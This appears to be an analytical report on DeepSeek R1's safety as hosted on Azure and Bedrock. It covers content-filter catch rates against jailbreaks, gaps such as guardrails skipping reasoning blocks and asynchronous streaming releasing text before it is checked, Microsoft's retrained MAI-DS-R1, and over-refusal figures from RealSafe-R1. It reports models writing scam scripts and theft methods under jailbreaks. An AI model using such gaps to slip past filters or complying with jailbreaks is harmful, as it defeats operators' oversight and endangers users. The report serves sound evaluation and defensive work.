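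|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 264 | 100 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 455 | 597 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (93%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 463 | 13,035 |

Platform 3 would catch eight more harmful requests than Platform 2 but block about 12,400 more harmless ones, which few customers would want. The choice between Platforms 1 and 2 is closer, and their false-positive rates are based on only one and six wrongly blocked prompts, respectively.

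Even at the strictest settings, between 7% and 47% of the jailbreaks got past the filters' input check. (Elsewhere Unit 42 counts 51 misses for Platform 1 instead of 58, which would make the upper figure 41%.) Looser settings should produce more misses and fewer false positives.

The false positives are a particular concern for R1, which DeepSeek trained mainly on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. Platform 2 wrongly blocked six prompts and Platform 1 blocked one, all of them requests to review code. A company that rents R1 to help its programmers should therefore test a strict filter on its own code first.

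### The output check depends on the model behind it

Unit 42 also tested the output filters alone, with the input filters off. The model itself refused or safely handled 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, which left 14 harmful responses for each platform to catch:

| Platform | Harmful responses caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 14 | 64% | 35–87% |
| 2 | 13 of 14 | 93% | 66–99.8% |
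| 3 | 8 of 14 | 57% | 29–82% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the three. Unit 42 gives much lower counts in another table (two, one and zero responses), probably because the input filters had already stopped most of the jailbreaks in that run.

Between 1% and 5% of the jailbreaks ended in a harmful response that reached the user. That looks good, but the model did most of the work. R1 would leave much more to the filter, because without one it gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of the jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own test. If the three output filters caught the same shares of those, the rates reaching the user would be

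$$0.859\times\tfrac{5}{14}\approx 31\% \qquad 0.859\times\tfrac{1}{14}\approx 6\% \qquad 0.859\times\tfrac{6}{14}\approx 37\%$$

These are rough figures, because the two tests used different jailbreaks and 14 responses are very few.

PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, reports that R1 failed 57.1% of the company's prompt-injection tests without Azure's filters and 40% with them. (Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to override the ones it already has.) The filters therefore removed about 30% of the failures. The platforms Unit 42 tested caught a much larger share of jailbreaks, though the two sets of attacks may have little in common.

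In PointGuard AI's tests of software supply-chain risks, the failure rate rose from 5.8% to 6.9% with the filters on. The company suggests that the filters might interfere with the model's useful behaviour. Chance is a simpler explanation, because a filter that only blocks text cannot make R1 write worse answers, and R1 may answer the same question differently on a second run. Chance could also explain AppSOC's malware result, where Azure's filters lowered R1's failure rate by only three percentage points.

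### Why a reasoning trace is harder to judge

A harmless-looking trace can lead to a harmful answer, but R1 also seems to commonly produce a harmful trace followed by a harmless answer. DeepSeek's HarmBench scores without a filter imply that the trace contained the only harmful text for about 23% of the requests. Even a perfect filter that read only the answers would miss all of those.

Developers train most safety classifiers on pairs of questions and answers, but a filter that reads the trace has to judge a different kind of text. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes traces as exploratory, with trial and error and self-contradiction. In the examples Li and colleagues examined, classifiers often overlooked harmful steps earlier in the trace because the conclusion was safe.

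To measure the effect, they collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial reasoning models, about half of them unsafe. Three AI safety experts labeled each one, and the majority decided. The team then ran six moderation tools on both sets and compared F1 scores:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of harmful texts that the tool flagged, *FP* the number of harmless texts that it flagged and *FN* the number of harmful texts that it missed. A perfect tool scores 100%. A tool that flags everything scores 67% on a set split evenly between harmful and harmless texts, which is a useful baseline.

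Li and colleagues report results for three of the four models. For all three, every tool scored lower on traces than on answers, by 0.2 to 35.2 percentage points. LlamaGuard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 44.7% on Grok-3's answers and 29.3% on its traces. Because the set was evenly split, these scores mean the classifier caught between 29% and 58% of the harmful answers but only 17% to 34% of the harmful traces, depending on how many harmless texts it flagged.

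The scores on ordinary answers were also poor. Only one of the 18 was above the 67% that a tool would get by flagging everything. Traces therefore made an existing weakness worse, and customers cannot assume that a filter works well on the answers.

A larger test used 2,200 human-labeled traces from eight models. Four of the models were open, including two of the smaller distilled versions of R1, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores for some of the classifiers.

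| Classifier | Open models' traces | Commercial models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60.7% | 44.8% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 72.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o with LlamaGuard 3's instructions | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o with Li and colleagues' instructions | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) with Li and colleagues' instructions | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| ReasoningShield (3B) | 91.8% | 81.4% |

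The team trained its own classifier, ReasoningShield, on 7,000 traces from the same four open models, which gave it an advantage in the first column. In the second column, an ordinary Qwen model with the team's instructions did slightly better than ReasoningShield.

The two GPT-4o rows may be the most useful to a host. Changing only the instructions, so that GPT-4o worked through the trace step by step before giving a verdict, raised its score on open models' traces by almost 12 points, about three-quarters of the gap between it and ReasoningShield. DeepSeek's own filter also uses a general model with a detailed review prompt, so a host could adapt a similar system to traces without training a new classifier.

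Different definitions of "unsafe" may explain some of the older tools' low scores. Li and colleagues counted a trace as unsafe even if it only hinted at a harmful method without enough detail to carry it out, and other developers may set a different threshold. OpenAI's tool also received only the trace, without the user's question. The team did not test the full R1, Azure AI Content Safety or Bedrock Guardrails, so the study gives good reason to doubt that a host's filter works well on traces, but it does not measure that filter's error rate.

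Reasoning traces take more computing to filter than answers because they are longer. In Li and colleagues' data, answers ran to about 500 tokens and traces to more than 3,000. R1's traces averaged 8,793 tokens on competition mathematics, so a filter that read such a trace and a 500-token answer would process nearly 19 times as much text as one that read only the answer. A small classifier reduces the computing needed. The 1-billion-parameter version of ReasoningShield needs 2.3 GB of graphics memory, compared with 135 GB for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and runs ten times as fast. Hosts could also feed a trace to an existing classifier in pieces. This improved the older tools, the best of which reached 85.3%, but it took more computing than running ReasoningShield's 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 92.5% in the same comparison.

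### Whether the hosts' filters read R1's trace

Amazon's guardrails don't check R1's reasoning trace on at least one of the serverless model's two interfaces. The guardrails check model responses but exclude "reasoning content blocks". According to AWS's *DeepSeek models*, the way a developer calls R1 determines whether its trace arrives in such a block.

With the Converse interface, Bedrock returns the trace in a reasoning block separate from the answer, so the exclusion applies. A developer who displays the trace is showing users text that the guardrail has not checked. With the older InvokeModel interface, Bedrock returns a single text field and no reasoning block. In AWS's sample code for InvokeModel, the prompt ends with an opening think tag, so R1's reply begins with reasoning. The guardrail probably checks that reasoning along with the answer, but AWS doesn't say so.

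AWS advises customers to limit R1 to 8,192 tokens per response because quality drops above that. This slightly widens the gap on Converse, since a long trace could use up the whole limit and leave only reasoning, which the guardrail ignores. Developers can avoid this by hiding the trace or by sending it to ApplyGuardrail as ordinary text.

Azure's filter probably scans R1's reasoning trace, though Microsoft doesn't confirm this directly. Microsoft puts the reasoning in the main content of the response, between think tags, and counts both reasoning and answer as content that the model generates. For the R1-0528 update, Microsoft states that prompts and completions pass through its default filter. A customer could test whether the filter covers the trace by asking a few questions that R1 discusses at length in its reasoning before refusing to answer.

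| Service | Where R1's trace appears | Does the filter read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | In the main text, between think tags | Probably |
| Bedrock, Converse | In a separate reasoning block | No |
| Bedrock, InvokeModel | Probably in the single text field | Probably |

The right choice depends on whether users can see the reasoning trace. A filter that reads the trace can stop a leak, but it may also block a good refusal, which protects nobody if the product hides the trace. Filtering only the final answer avoids these false positives and costs less, but it is safe only if users never see the reasoning.

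### Streaming

When a product streams R1's response, the host can either delay the text until the content filter has checked it or let users read it before the check finishes. Both hosts delay it by default, but customers can choose the faster option.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways a Bedrock guardrail can check a response as it streams. In the default "synchronous" mode, the guardrail holds back one or more pieces of the response, checks them and then releases them. In "asynchronous" mode, Bedrock sends each piece immediately and checks it in the background. If the guardrail finds something harmful, it blocks the rest, but the user may already have read the first part. Asynchronous mode also can't mask personal information. Developers have the same choice with the streaming version of Converse.

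On Azure, the default is similar. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Azure collects the text in a buffer, filters it, and then returns or blocks it. Customers can switch to an "Asynchronous Filter", which releases text immediately. Microsoft then guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the harmful text, after which the stream stops. Microsoft wrote this guidance for OpenAI's models, and the guarantee may not apply to R1.

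A thousand characters is about 170 words of English, which is a small part of a long set of instructions but more than enough for a password, a home address or a song verse.

Developers may accept this risk because the default can make a product feel slow. One person in the forum thread switched to asynchronous filtering and wrote that the model "started responding in lightning speed". AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow To Stream*, a help page for people building AI software, lists the same change as a fix that users have reported, but doesn't mention that text may then appear before the filter has checked it.

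A developer who hides R1's trace gains less from that change. The user already waits while R1 writes its reasoning, which may take thousands of tokens, so holding back a much shorter answer for a check adds little delay. The speed matters more in products that show the trace as R1 writes it, but unchecked reasoning can also reach the user in those products.

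## MAI-DS-R1: Microsoft's retrained version of the model

A filter can stop R1's harmful answers from reaching the user, but it doesn't stop R1 from writing them. Microsoft also tried to change what R1 writes. Its AI division trained the full model further and released the result, MAI-DS-R1, on 17 April 2025, on Azure and as a download.

Microsoft wanted the retrained model to answer political questions that R1 had refused or answered by repeating the Chinese government's line, and to refuse harmful requests that R1 had complied with. These aims could easily conflict, because training a model on hundreds of thousands of examples of answering sensitive questions might also make it more willing to answer dangerous ones. Publicity for the model emphasised the first aim. GitHub advertised access to "previously restricted information" and did not mention harmful requests.

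### The training data

About three-quarters of the training examples were political. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, describe roughly 350,000 examples on "blocked topics", which they built in four steps:

1. They collected keywords for these topics and filtered them.
2. They turned the keywords into questions.
3. They translated the questions into various languages.
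4. They had R1 and Microsoft's internal models write a reasoning trace and an answer for each question.

R1 could still supply some answers to the questions it often avoids, since it answered about three in ten such questions in Microsoft's own test. The team could have kept R1's usable answers and taken the rest from other models, though it doesn't explain how it chose the answers.

The reasoning traces may have mattered as much as the answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that when the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refused a question, it often stopped reasoning almost as soon as it had started. Skipping the reasoning doesn't seem to cause many refusals by itself, since the model refused only 3 out of 100 questions on harmless topics when the researchers forced it to skip. Still, examples with full traces give the model reasoning to write where it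 used to stop.

The other 110,000 examples concern safety. They come from Tulu 3, an open training set published by the Allen Institute for AI, and belong to three collections:

- **CoCoNot:** requests that a model should decline for various reasons, including danger and missing information.
- **WildJailbreak:** harmful requests, both plain and disguised as jailbreaks, together with harmless requests that resemble them.
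- **WildGuardMix:** prompts and responses that its developers assembled to train safety classifiers.

Microsoft says on the model's catalogue page that it also ran these requests through R1 to get traces and answers. R1 complies with many harmful requests, so some of its answers could have taught the new model to do the same.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, faced the same problem when they retrained the smaller distilled versions of R1. They told R1 to refuse whenever it found a clear risk while reasoning, then discarded every response without an explicit refusal. This left 15,000 examples, about a seventh of Microsoft's safety set. Microsoft doesn't describe a similar filtering step. In a data summary from December, Microsoft (2025) confirms only that it cleaned or modified the data before training. It also says training began in March, less than seven weeks before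 the release.

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many hosts, describes the 350,000 political examples used to retrain Microsoft's version of the model as "safety-alignment samples". Counting them as safety data would make the safety training look four times as large as it was.

### Political refusals and R1-1776

Retraining can remove only the political refusals that come from R1's weights, not those that DeepSeek's own service adds. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through that service in February and March 2025 with questions on 646 sensitive topics, and some of the replies were error messages instead of answers. Those errors don't occur when another host runs the weights, but the refusals that come from the weights remain, whether R1 runs on Azure, Amazon or a private server.

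Perplexity, an American AI search company, had already tried to remove these. It released its retrained R1 in mid-February 2025 as R1-1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Perplexity hired experts to look for pro-government bias in the model.

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's political refusals when people run it locally, reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the prompts came from users, and Perplexity selected them with a detection system built for the purpose. Perplexity then wrote factual answers to them, with reasoning in R1's style. The retraining had no separate safety aim, and Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, gives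 its purpose as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship.

Perplexity tested the result on about 1,000 sensitive prompts, using people and language models as judges. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the judges rated every response uncensored.

Microsoft ran a larger test of all three models with 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. It counted how many prompts each model answered and used an internal language model to score the relevance of each response from 0 to 4.

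| | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Average relevance score | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |

The two retrained models are level on the first measure, where the gap of 0.2 percentage points is about seven prompts. Perplexity's claim therefore held up in a competitor's test. (Microsoft's announcement gives MAI-DS-R1's advantage over R1 as "2.2x". The model actually answered 3.2 times as many prompts, or 2.2 times *more*.)

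The relevance scores are harder to interpret. Hassan and colleagues think R1-1776 scored lower because its answers follow a template and sometimes miss the point. Their example is a question about the pros and cons of population control. R1 responded with a paragraph praising the Chinese government's population policy. R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1 both listed pros, cons and "key considerations" in almost the same layout. The example clearly shows what was wrong with R1, but R1-1776's answer has no obvious fault. Microsoft's judge may simply give higher scores to the style of Microsoft's models, some of which helped write MAI-DS-R1's training answers.

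Neither measure checks whether an answer is true or balanced. A model could answer every question about Taiwan, stay on the subject and still get the history wrong.

A better result on this test also doesn't mean that a model handles harmful requests more safely, because a question about Taiwan's status, for example, is not a request for help with a crime. The change may even be a drawback for some operators, as Microsoft warns in its model card that the retrained model's political answers could conflict with local laws.

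One of DeepSeek's own updates seems to have gone in the opposite direction. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports, based on data from the project SpeechMap, that V3-0324, an update of DeepSeek-V3, was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original.

### Harmful requests

Microsoft's harm test seems to have begun as a check for side effects. Hassan and colleagues write that they ran it to see "if our post-training elevated the risk of generating harmful content". They gave the three models 320 requests from HarmBench and had a publicly available classifier judge the trace and the answer separately. These are the attack success rates:

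| Text judged | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Trace | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |

MAI-DS-R1 cut R1's rate by more than half in both kinds of text, as Microsoft claims.

R1-1776 is a useful comparison because Perplexity removed the political refusals without trying to reduce harm. It gave 13 more harmful answers than R1, a difference that could be due to chance. Eight of the 13 were on misinformation. Training a model to stop avoiding political subjects might well make it more compliant in that category, but eight is a small number. On this evidence, removing the refusals did not make R1 safer or much less safe.

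MAI-DS-R1's lower rates therefore probably come from the 110,000 safety examples. Microsoft could have tested this directly by training a version on only the political examples, but it reports no such experiment.

### Song lyrics and the headline

Much of the improvement in answers comes from copyright requests. Microsoft gives only percentages, but the number of requests of each kind can be worked out from them. On standard requests, the three models' rates of 25.8%, 28.9% and 12.6% match 41, 46 and 20 successes out of 159. The same method gives 81 contextual requests and 80 copyright requests. The total is 320, and each count is close to four-fifths of the matching count of text requests in the full HarmBench set (200, 100 and 100).

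| Kind of request | Number | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 | Fewer than R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 159 | 41 | 46 | 20 | 21 |
| Contextual | 81 | 40 | 45 | 26 | 14 |
| Copyright | 80 | 60 | 63 | 21 | 39 |
| All | 320 | 141 | 154 | 67 | 74 |

Harmful answers fell from 141 to 67, and 39 of the 74 that MAI-DS-R1 avoided were copyright violations. Without the copyright requests, R1's rate and MAI-DS-R1's rate are

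$$\frac{41+40}{240}\approx 34\% \qquad \frac{20+26}{240}\approx 19\%$$

That is a reduction of 43%, a substantial improvement but less than the "more than half" in Microsoft's announcement.

Copyright matters to companies that could be sued over it. In Microsoft's first sample response, MAI-DS-R1 refuses to write out the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", which both R1 and R1-1776 supplied. The 43% figure is more relevant to customers worried about weapons or fraud. On Azure, the model's improvement on copyright overlaps with the default check for known text.

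MAI-DS-R1 improved least, in relative terms, on contextual requests, and still answered 26 of the 81. These requests are a better guide to real danger than the standard ones because a search engine is little help with them.

### Results by subject

Microsoft also divides the same 320 requests by subject. Converting the percentages for each subject to counts gives the same totals, so the group sizes are probably right.

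| Subject | Requests | Answers, R1 | Answers, MAI-DS-R1 | Traces, R1 | Traces, MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 80 | 60 | 21 | 37 | 5 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 27 | 17 | 28 | 14 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 10 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 27 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 42 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 7 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other harmful content | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
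| All | 320 | 141 | 67 | 126 | 43 |

The best result was on illegal activities, where harmful answers fell from ten to one. Results on chemical and biological threats also improved considerably, but six of the 42 answers were still harmful, which is worrying for that subject.

MAI-DS-R1 did only slightly better than R1 on cybercrime requests, giving harmful answers to 38.5% of them compared with R1's 51.9%. The difference is seven requests, and some of it could be due to chance. Excluding copyright requests, MAI-DS-R1 still gave 46 harmful answers, 37 of which were about cybercrime or misinformation. Azure's four main filter categories don't clearly cover cybercrime, so a customer who combines the retrained model with the default filter may still lack protection against harmful cybercrime answers.

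### What the trace figures leave open

MAI-DS-R1's traces improved more than its answers. Harmful traces fell by 66% overall and by 57% excluding copyright requests. On chemical and biological threats, R1's traces were harmful more often than its answers, but MAI-DS-R1 produced almost equal numbers of harmful traces (seven) and harmful answers (six).

Microsoft doesn't report how often harm appears in either the reasoning trace or the answer, which is the rate that matters to a user who can read both. If every harmful trace from MAI-DS-R1 came with a harmful answer, 67 of the 320 responses contained harm somewhere. If the two never coincided, 110 did, so the rate is between 21% and 34%. For R1, the same reasoning gives 44% to 83%, and DeepSeek's own HarmBench figure for the unfiltered model, with the trace included, implies 65%.

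Microsoft also lists "parse errors" without explaining them. They are probably responses that its software could not split into trace and answer, or could not score. Among the traces, R1 had 26 such errors, R1-1776 had 67 and MAI-DS-R1 had none. The published percentages work only if Microsoft kept these responses in the total, presumably as harmless ones. Leaving them out changes the trace rates for R1, R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1 to

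$$\frac{126}{294}\approx 43\% \qquad \frac{104}{253}\approx 41\% \qquad \frac{43}{320}\approx 13\%$$

R1-1776's apparent advantage over R1 almost disappears, and MAI-DS-R1's lead over both grows. Microsoft's published figures may therefore undersell its model here.

### How MAI-DS-R1 refuses

Hassan and colleagues print full responses to a few requests, which show differences that may not be clear from the numbers. When asked for a romance scam script, R1 and R1-1776 both wrote one and labeled it educational. MAI-DS-R1 declined and offered warning signs and places to get help, which is a safe response in DeepSeek's terms.

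Another request was for a list of cars that are easy to steal and how to steal them. MAI-DS-R1's response began with a statement that it could not give instructions for illegal activities, but then listed much the same vehicles as R1's response and described their weak points, in less detail but with some of the same methods. A classifier could reasonably score that response as a success or a failure. Microsoft doesn't report how often the classifier's verdicts matched those of human judges, so it is unclear how many of MAI-DS-R1's successes were responses that opened with a similar disclaimer and then gave a milder version of the answer.

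### Reasoning after retraining

Retraining can damage a model's other abilities, and Microsoft ran about 20 benchmarks to look for this. Four of them give a fair picture:

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| School mathematics in Chinese (MGSM) | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
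| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

MAI-DS-R1 kept R1's performance on most of these tests. The identical AIME scores are weak evidence of this, because the exam has only 30 problems. R1-1776 lost more than eight percentage points on mathematics in Chinese, although Perplexity had reported that the model's reasoning was intact.

The jump in the programming score is suspicious because neither set of training examples was about code. All of the gain comes from problems in which the model completes existing code, where the score rose from 26% to 54%. On problems that require a new program, the score fell from 70.0% to 69.2%. Microsoft limited responses to about 8,000 tokens in the main programming test. R1 may have reached this limit while still reasoning, and MAI-DS-R1 may have finished more often without being any better at programming.

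### What Microsoft did not report

Microsoft published no jailbreak test of MAI-DS-R1, which is surprising because one of the three safety collections it trained the model on consists largely of jailbreaks. Testing whether that training had worked was the obvious next step. Microsoft describes no attack method for the HarmBench test, so it probably sent the requests unchanged. The model card warns that the model may "be vulnerable to adversarial prompts".

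RealSafe-R1 suggests how much jailbreaks could matter. Zhang and colleagues scored responses from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. On plain harmful requests, retraining cut the average score of the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 from 0.25 to 0.00. When an automated attack rewrote the requests, retraining cut it from 0.73 to 0.27, so some attacks still worked. MAI-DS-R1 answered 20.9% of Microsoft's requests without any reported jailbreak, so its rate under attack is probably well above that. An automated search for jailbreaks like Cisco's would be a much harder test.

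Microsoft also did not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested their own retrained models on 250 safe prompts designed to trigger refusals from cautious models. The share of prompts fully refused by their 32-billion-parameter model rose from 4.8% before retraining to 18.8% after. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 8.4% to 88.8%, which makes that model close to useless for such questions. The paper calls the overall change a "slight increase", which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

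MAI-DS-R1 may have avoided the problem of refusing harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues trained only on requests that the model should refuse, whereas most of Microsoft's examples teach the model to answer. WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which would help if Microsoft kept them. Confirming this would require testing the model on harmless requests.

Microsoft applied its default filter to the model on Azure but reported no results with the filter on, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 67 harmful answers the filter would have caught.

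No outside team appears to have published a harm test of MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft chose the training data and ran the evaluation, so it had an interest in a good result. But it also published a breakdown showing that much of the improvement was in copyright and little was in cybercrime.

### Availability in 2026

Azure no longer offers MAI-DS-R1. A mirrored copy of Microsoft's retirement list from April 2026 gives its retirement date as 27 February 2026, about ten months after the release. The official schedule from June no longer mentions the model, which is consistent with its retirement.

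The suggested replacement on the list is "any DeepSeek model" in the catalogue, which then included the original R1. Microsoft did not plan to retire that model until 13 August, so for more than five months Azure customers could rent hosted versions of R1 from DeepSeek but not the one Microsoft had made safer. Microsoft doesn't explain why it withdrew its own version first, but demand may have been low. The October 2025 copy of Microsoft's Hugging Face page for the model shows 284 downloads in the previous month and no partner service running it.

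Users can still download the weights of MAI-DS-R1 and run the model themselves. OpenRouter's page for the model links to the weights but lists no price or host. At two bytes each, the 671 billion weights take up about 1.3 terabytes, so running them requires more hardware than most R1 users have, though Microsoft also released compressed copies.

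## How much of the safety lies in the wrapper

Comparing the safety in R1's weights with the safety the wrapper adds requires the model's harm rates with and without a filter. Testers have published many rates for the bare model, but they range from 25% to 100%.

### Why the bare-model rates disagree

Two further tests help explain the spread. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave R1 harmful requests from several public collections, including 5,694 from AirBench, which draws on company policies and government regulations, and 377 for help with cyberattacks. They also ran 200 conversations in which R1 had to phish another language model that played the victim. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) covers a test of the R1-0528 update with 120 plain requests and 96 jailbreaks.

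| Tester | Requests | Plain or jailbreak | Judge | Text judged | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1,120 of its own | Plain | GPT-4o | Unclear | 25.2% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* (R1-0528) | 120 | Plain | StrongREJECT | Unclear | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek | HarmBench | Plain | GPT-4o | Answer | 42.0% |
| Microsoft | 320 from HarmBench | Plain | Public classifier | Answer | 44.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5,694 from AirBench | Plain | GPT-4o | Answer | 48.4% |
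| DeepSeek | HarmBench | Plain | GPT-4o | Trace and answer | 65.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 377 on cyberattacks | Plain | GPT-4o | Answer | 92.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 phishing conversations | Plain | GPT-4o | Whole conversation | 100% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* (R1-0528) | 96 | Jailbreak | StrongREJECT | Unclear | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek | Its own, with templates | Jailbreak | GPT-4o | Unclear | 85.9% |
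| NIST (R1-0528) | Overtly malicious requests | One common jailbreak | Unclear | Unclear | 94% |
| Cisco | 50 from HarmBench | Automated search | Software and people | Unclear | 100% |

Cisco's row may include DeepSeek's own filter, because Cisco doesn't say where it sent its prompts.

Jailbreaks account for much of the spread. In DeepSeek's tests, the rate of harmful responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9% when its team put questions from the same set inside jailbreak templates. But the subject can matter almost as much. With the same judge and no jailbreak, Zhou and colleagues got 48.4% on AirBench's broad mix and 92.6% on cyberattacks. The *FlagEval Findings Report* also ranks cybercrime worst, with 15 harmful responses out of 20, and harassment best, with none.

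The definitions of harm also differ. Zhou and colleagues counted an AirBench response as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the malicious request. DeepSeek also counted answers as safe if they acknowledged the risk and gave suitable cautions, so its lower figure for plain questions is unsurprising.

The two jailbreak results for R1-0528, 39.6% and 94%, are the hardest to reconcile because they are for the same model. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, while NIST's figure is the share of requests the model "responded to". The testers also used different jailbreaks, and some work far better than others on a given model. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

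DeepSeek's and Microsoft's rates agree most closely on HarmBench with the reasoning trace left out, where they differ by the equivalent of about seven responses in Microsoft's set of 320. The teams got these similar rates with different judges and probably different selections of requests, so this is the best-supported rate for the bare model, although song lyrics inflate it.

The evaluations agree less about whether R1's reasoning traces are less safe than its answers. Zhou and colleagues found that they were on most of their benchmarks, and DeepSeek's results suggest the same. Microsoft found the answers less safe overall, because copyright violations were much more common in them than in the traces.

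The most relevant row for a customer is the one closest to its own use. Without a filter, a customer can reasonably expect a general chat assistant to comply with between 25% and 48% of plainly harmful requests. For a programming assistant that people might ask to attack computer systems, the rate could be over 90%.

### Dividing the credit

Only DeepSeek has published results for R1 with a filter on and off across a broad set of harmful questions, so the division below uses its figures and applies to its filter. The starting point is an imaginary model that gives a harmful answer to every question. R1's weights get credit for the harm that the bare model avoids, and the filter gets credit for what it then removes. If *u* is the unsafe rate in percent without the filter and *r* the rate with it, then

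$$\text{filter's share}=\frac{u-r}{100-r}$$

For plain questions, the weights avert 74.8 percentage points of harm and the filter 16.7. For jailbreaks, the figures are 14.1 and 81.6. The filter's shares are therefore

$$\frac{16.7}{91.5}\approx 18\% \qquad \frac{81.6}{95.7}\approx 85\%$$

Most of R1's safety on plain questions comes from the model itself, and most of its safety against jailbreaks comes from the software around it.

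The 85% partly reflects how little R1's weights do against jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model and the same filter, is much harder to jailbreak. The filter's share for V3 on jailbreaks is only

$$\frac{36.4-2.3}{100-2.3}\approx 35\%$$

V3 isn't safer than R1 in every test, though. Zhou and colleagues rated 51.6% of R1's AirBench responses safe, compared with 38.8% of V3's.

These shares also depend on crediting the weights before the filter. When R1 refuses a request, the calculation gives R1 all the credit, even if the filter would have caught a harmful answer. Crediting the filter first requires the further assumption that it would catch the same share of the imaginary model's harmful responses as it caught of R1's, which was 66% for plain questions and 95% for jailbreaks. The table divides 100 harmful responses from the imaginary model on this basis.

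| | R1, plain | R1, jailbreaks | V3, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weights prevent it | 25.2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Only the filter prevents it | 16.7 | 81.6 | 34.1 |
| Either would prevent it | 49.6 | 13.4 | 59.6 |
| Neither prevents it | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| **Filter's share, weights credited first** | 18% | 85% | 35% |
| **Filter's share, filter credited first** | 72% | 99% | 96% |

(The 25.2 in the first row matches R1's unsafe rate on plain questions only by coincidence.)

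On plain questions, the filter's share ranges from 18% to 72% depending on which layer is counted first, because each layer alone would stop the same harmful responses in about half of cases. On jailbreaks, R1's weights stop so little that the order hardly matters. The two layers overlap most for V3, so the filter's share changes most for that model.

Which to credit first, the weights or the filter, depends on the decision being made. A host that already has R1 and is deciding whether to add a filter should credit the weights first, because it wants to know what the filter adds. A developer that already runs a filter and is deciding whether to pay for more safety training should credit the filter first. Game theorists often average the credit over the possible orders, which gives a "Shapley value". By this measure, the filter's share is 45% for R1 on plain questions, 92% for R1 on jailbreaks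 and 65% for V3 on jailbreaks.

All of these figures rest on assumptions:

- The imaginary model gives a harmful answer every time. Some of DeepSeek's questions probably have harmless answers that even a fully compliant model would give. If such a model answered only 60% of the plain questions harmfully, the filter's share with the weights credited first would be 32% instead of 18%. The jailbreak share is less sensitive, and would rise from 85% to 95% if the model answered 90% of those prompts harmfully.
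- The weights' credit includes everything that shaped R1's answers, from web pages to the data DeepSeek reused from V3. It doesn't measure the brief harmlessness training on its own.
- DeepSeek ran the filter over the same responses it had scored without it, or over new ones that were no more harmful on average.
- GPT-4o judged responses equally well with the filter on and off.
- A withdrawn response does no harm, although a user may have read part of it first.
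- All unsafe responses count equally. Zhou and colleagues' phishing test gives a reason to doubt this, because R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for its skill at manipulating the victim and V3 scored 2.17.
- The filter's catch rate would hold for harmful answers that R1 didn't write. This matters only for the second order and for the overlap. In its favour, the catch rates for R1 and V3 differ by less than four points on either kind of prompt, although the bare models behave very differently on jailbreaks. But the requests R1 handles safely may be the most blatant ones, which a filter would also find easiest. Its true share would then be even higher.

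Safety depends more on the filter when users can see the reasoning trace. If the filter is credited only with the safety that the model's weights don't already provide, its share on HarmBench is 40% for answers alone and 61% when the trace is also counted.

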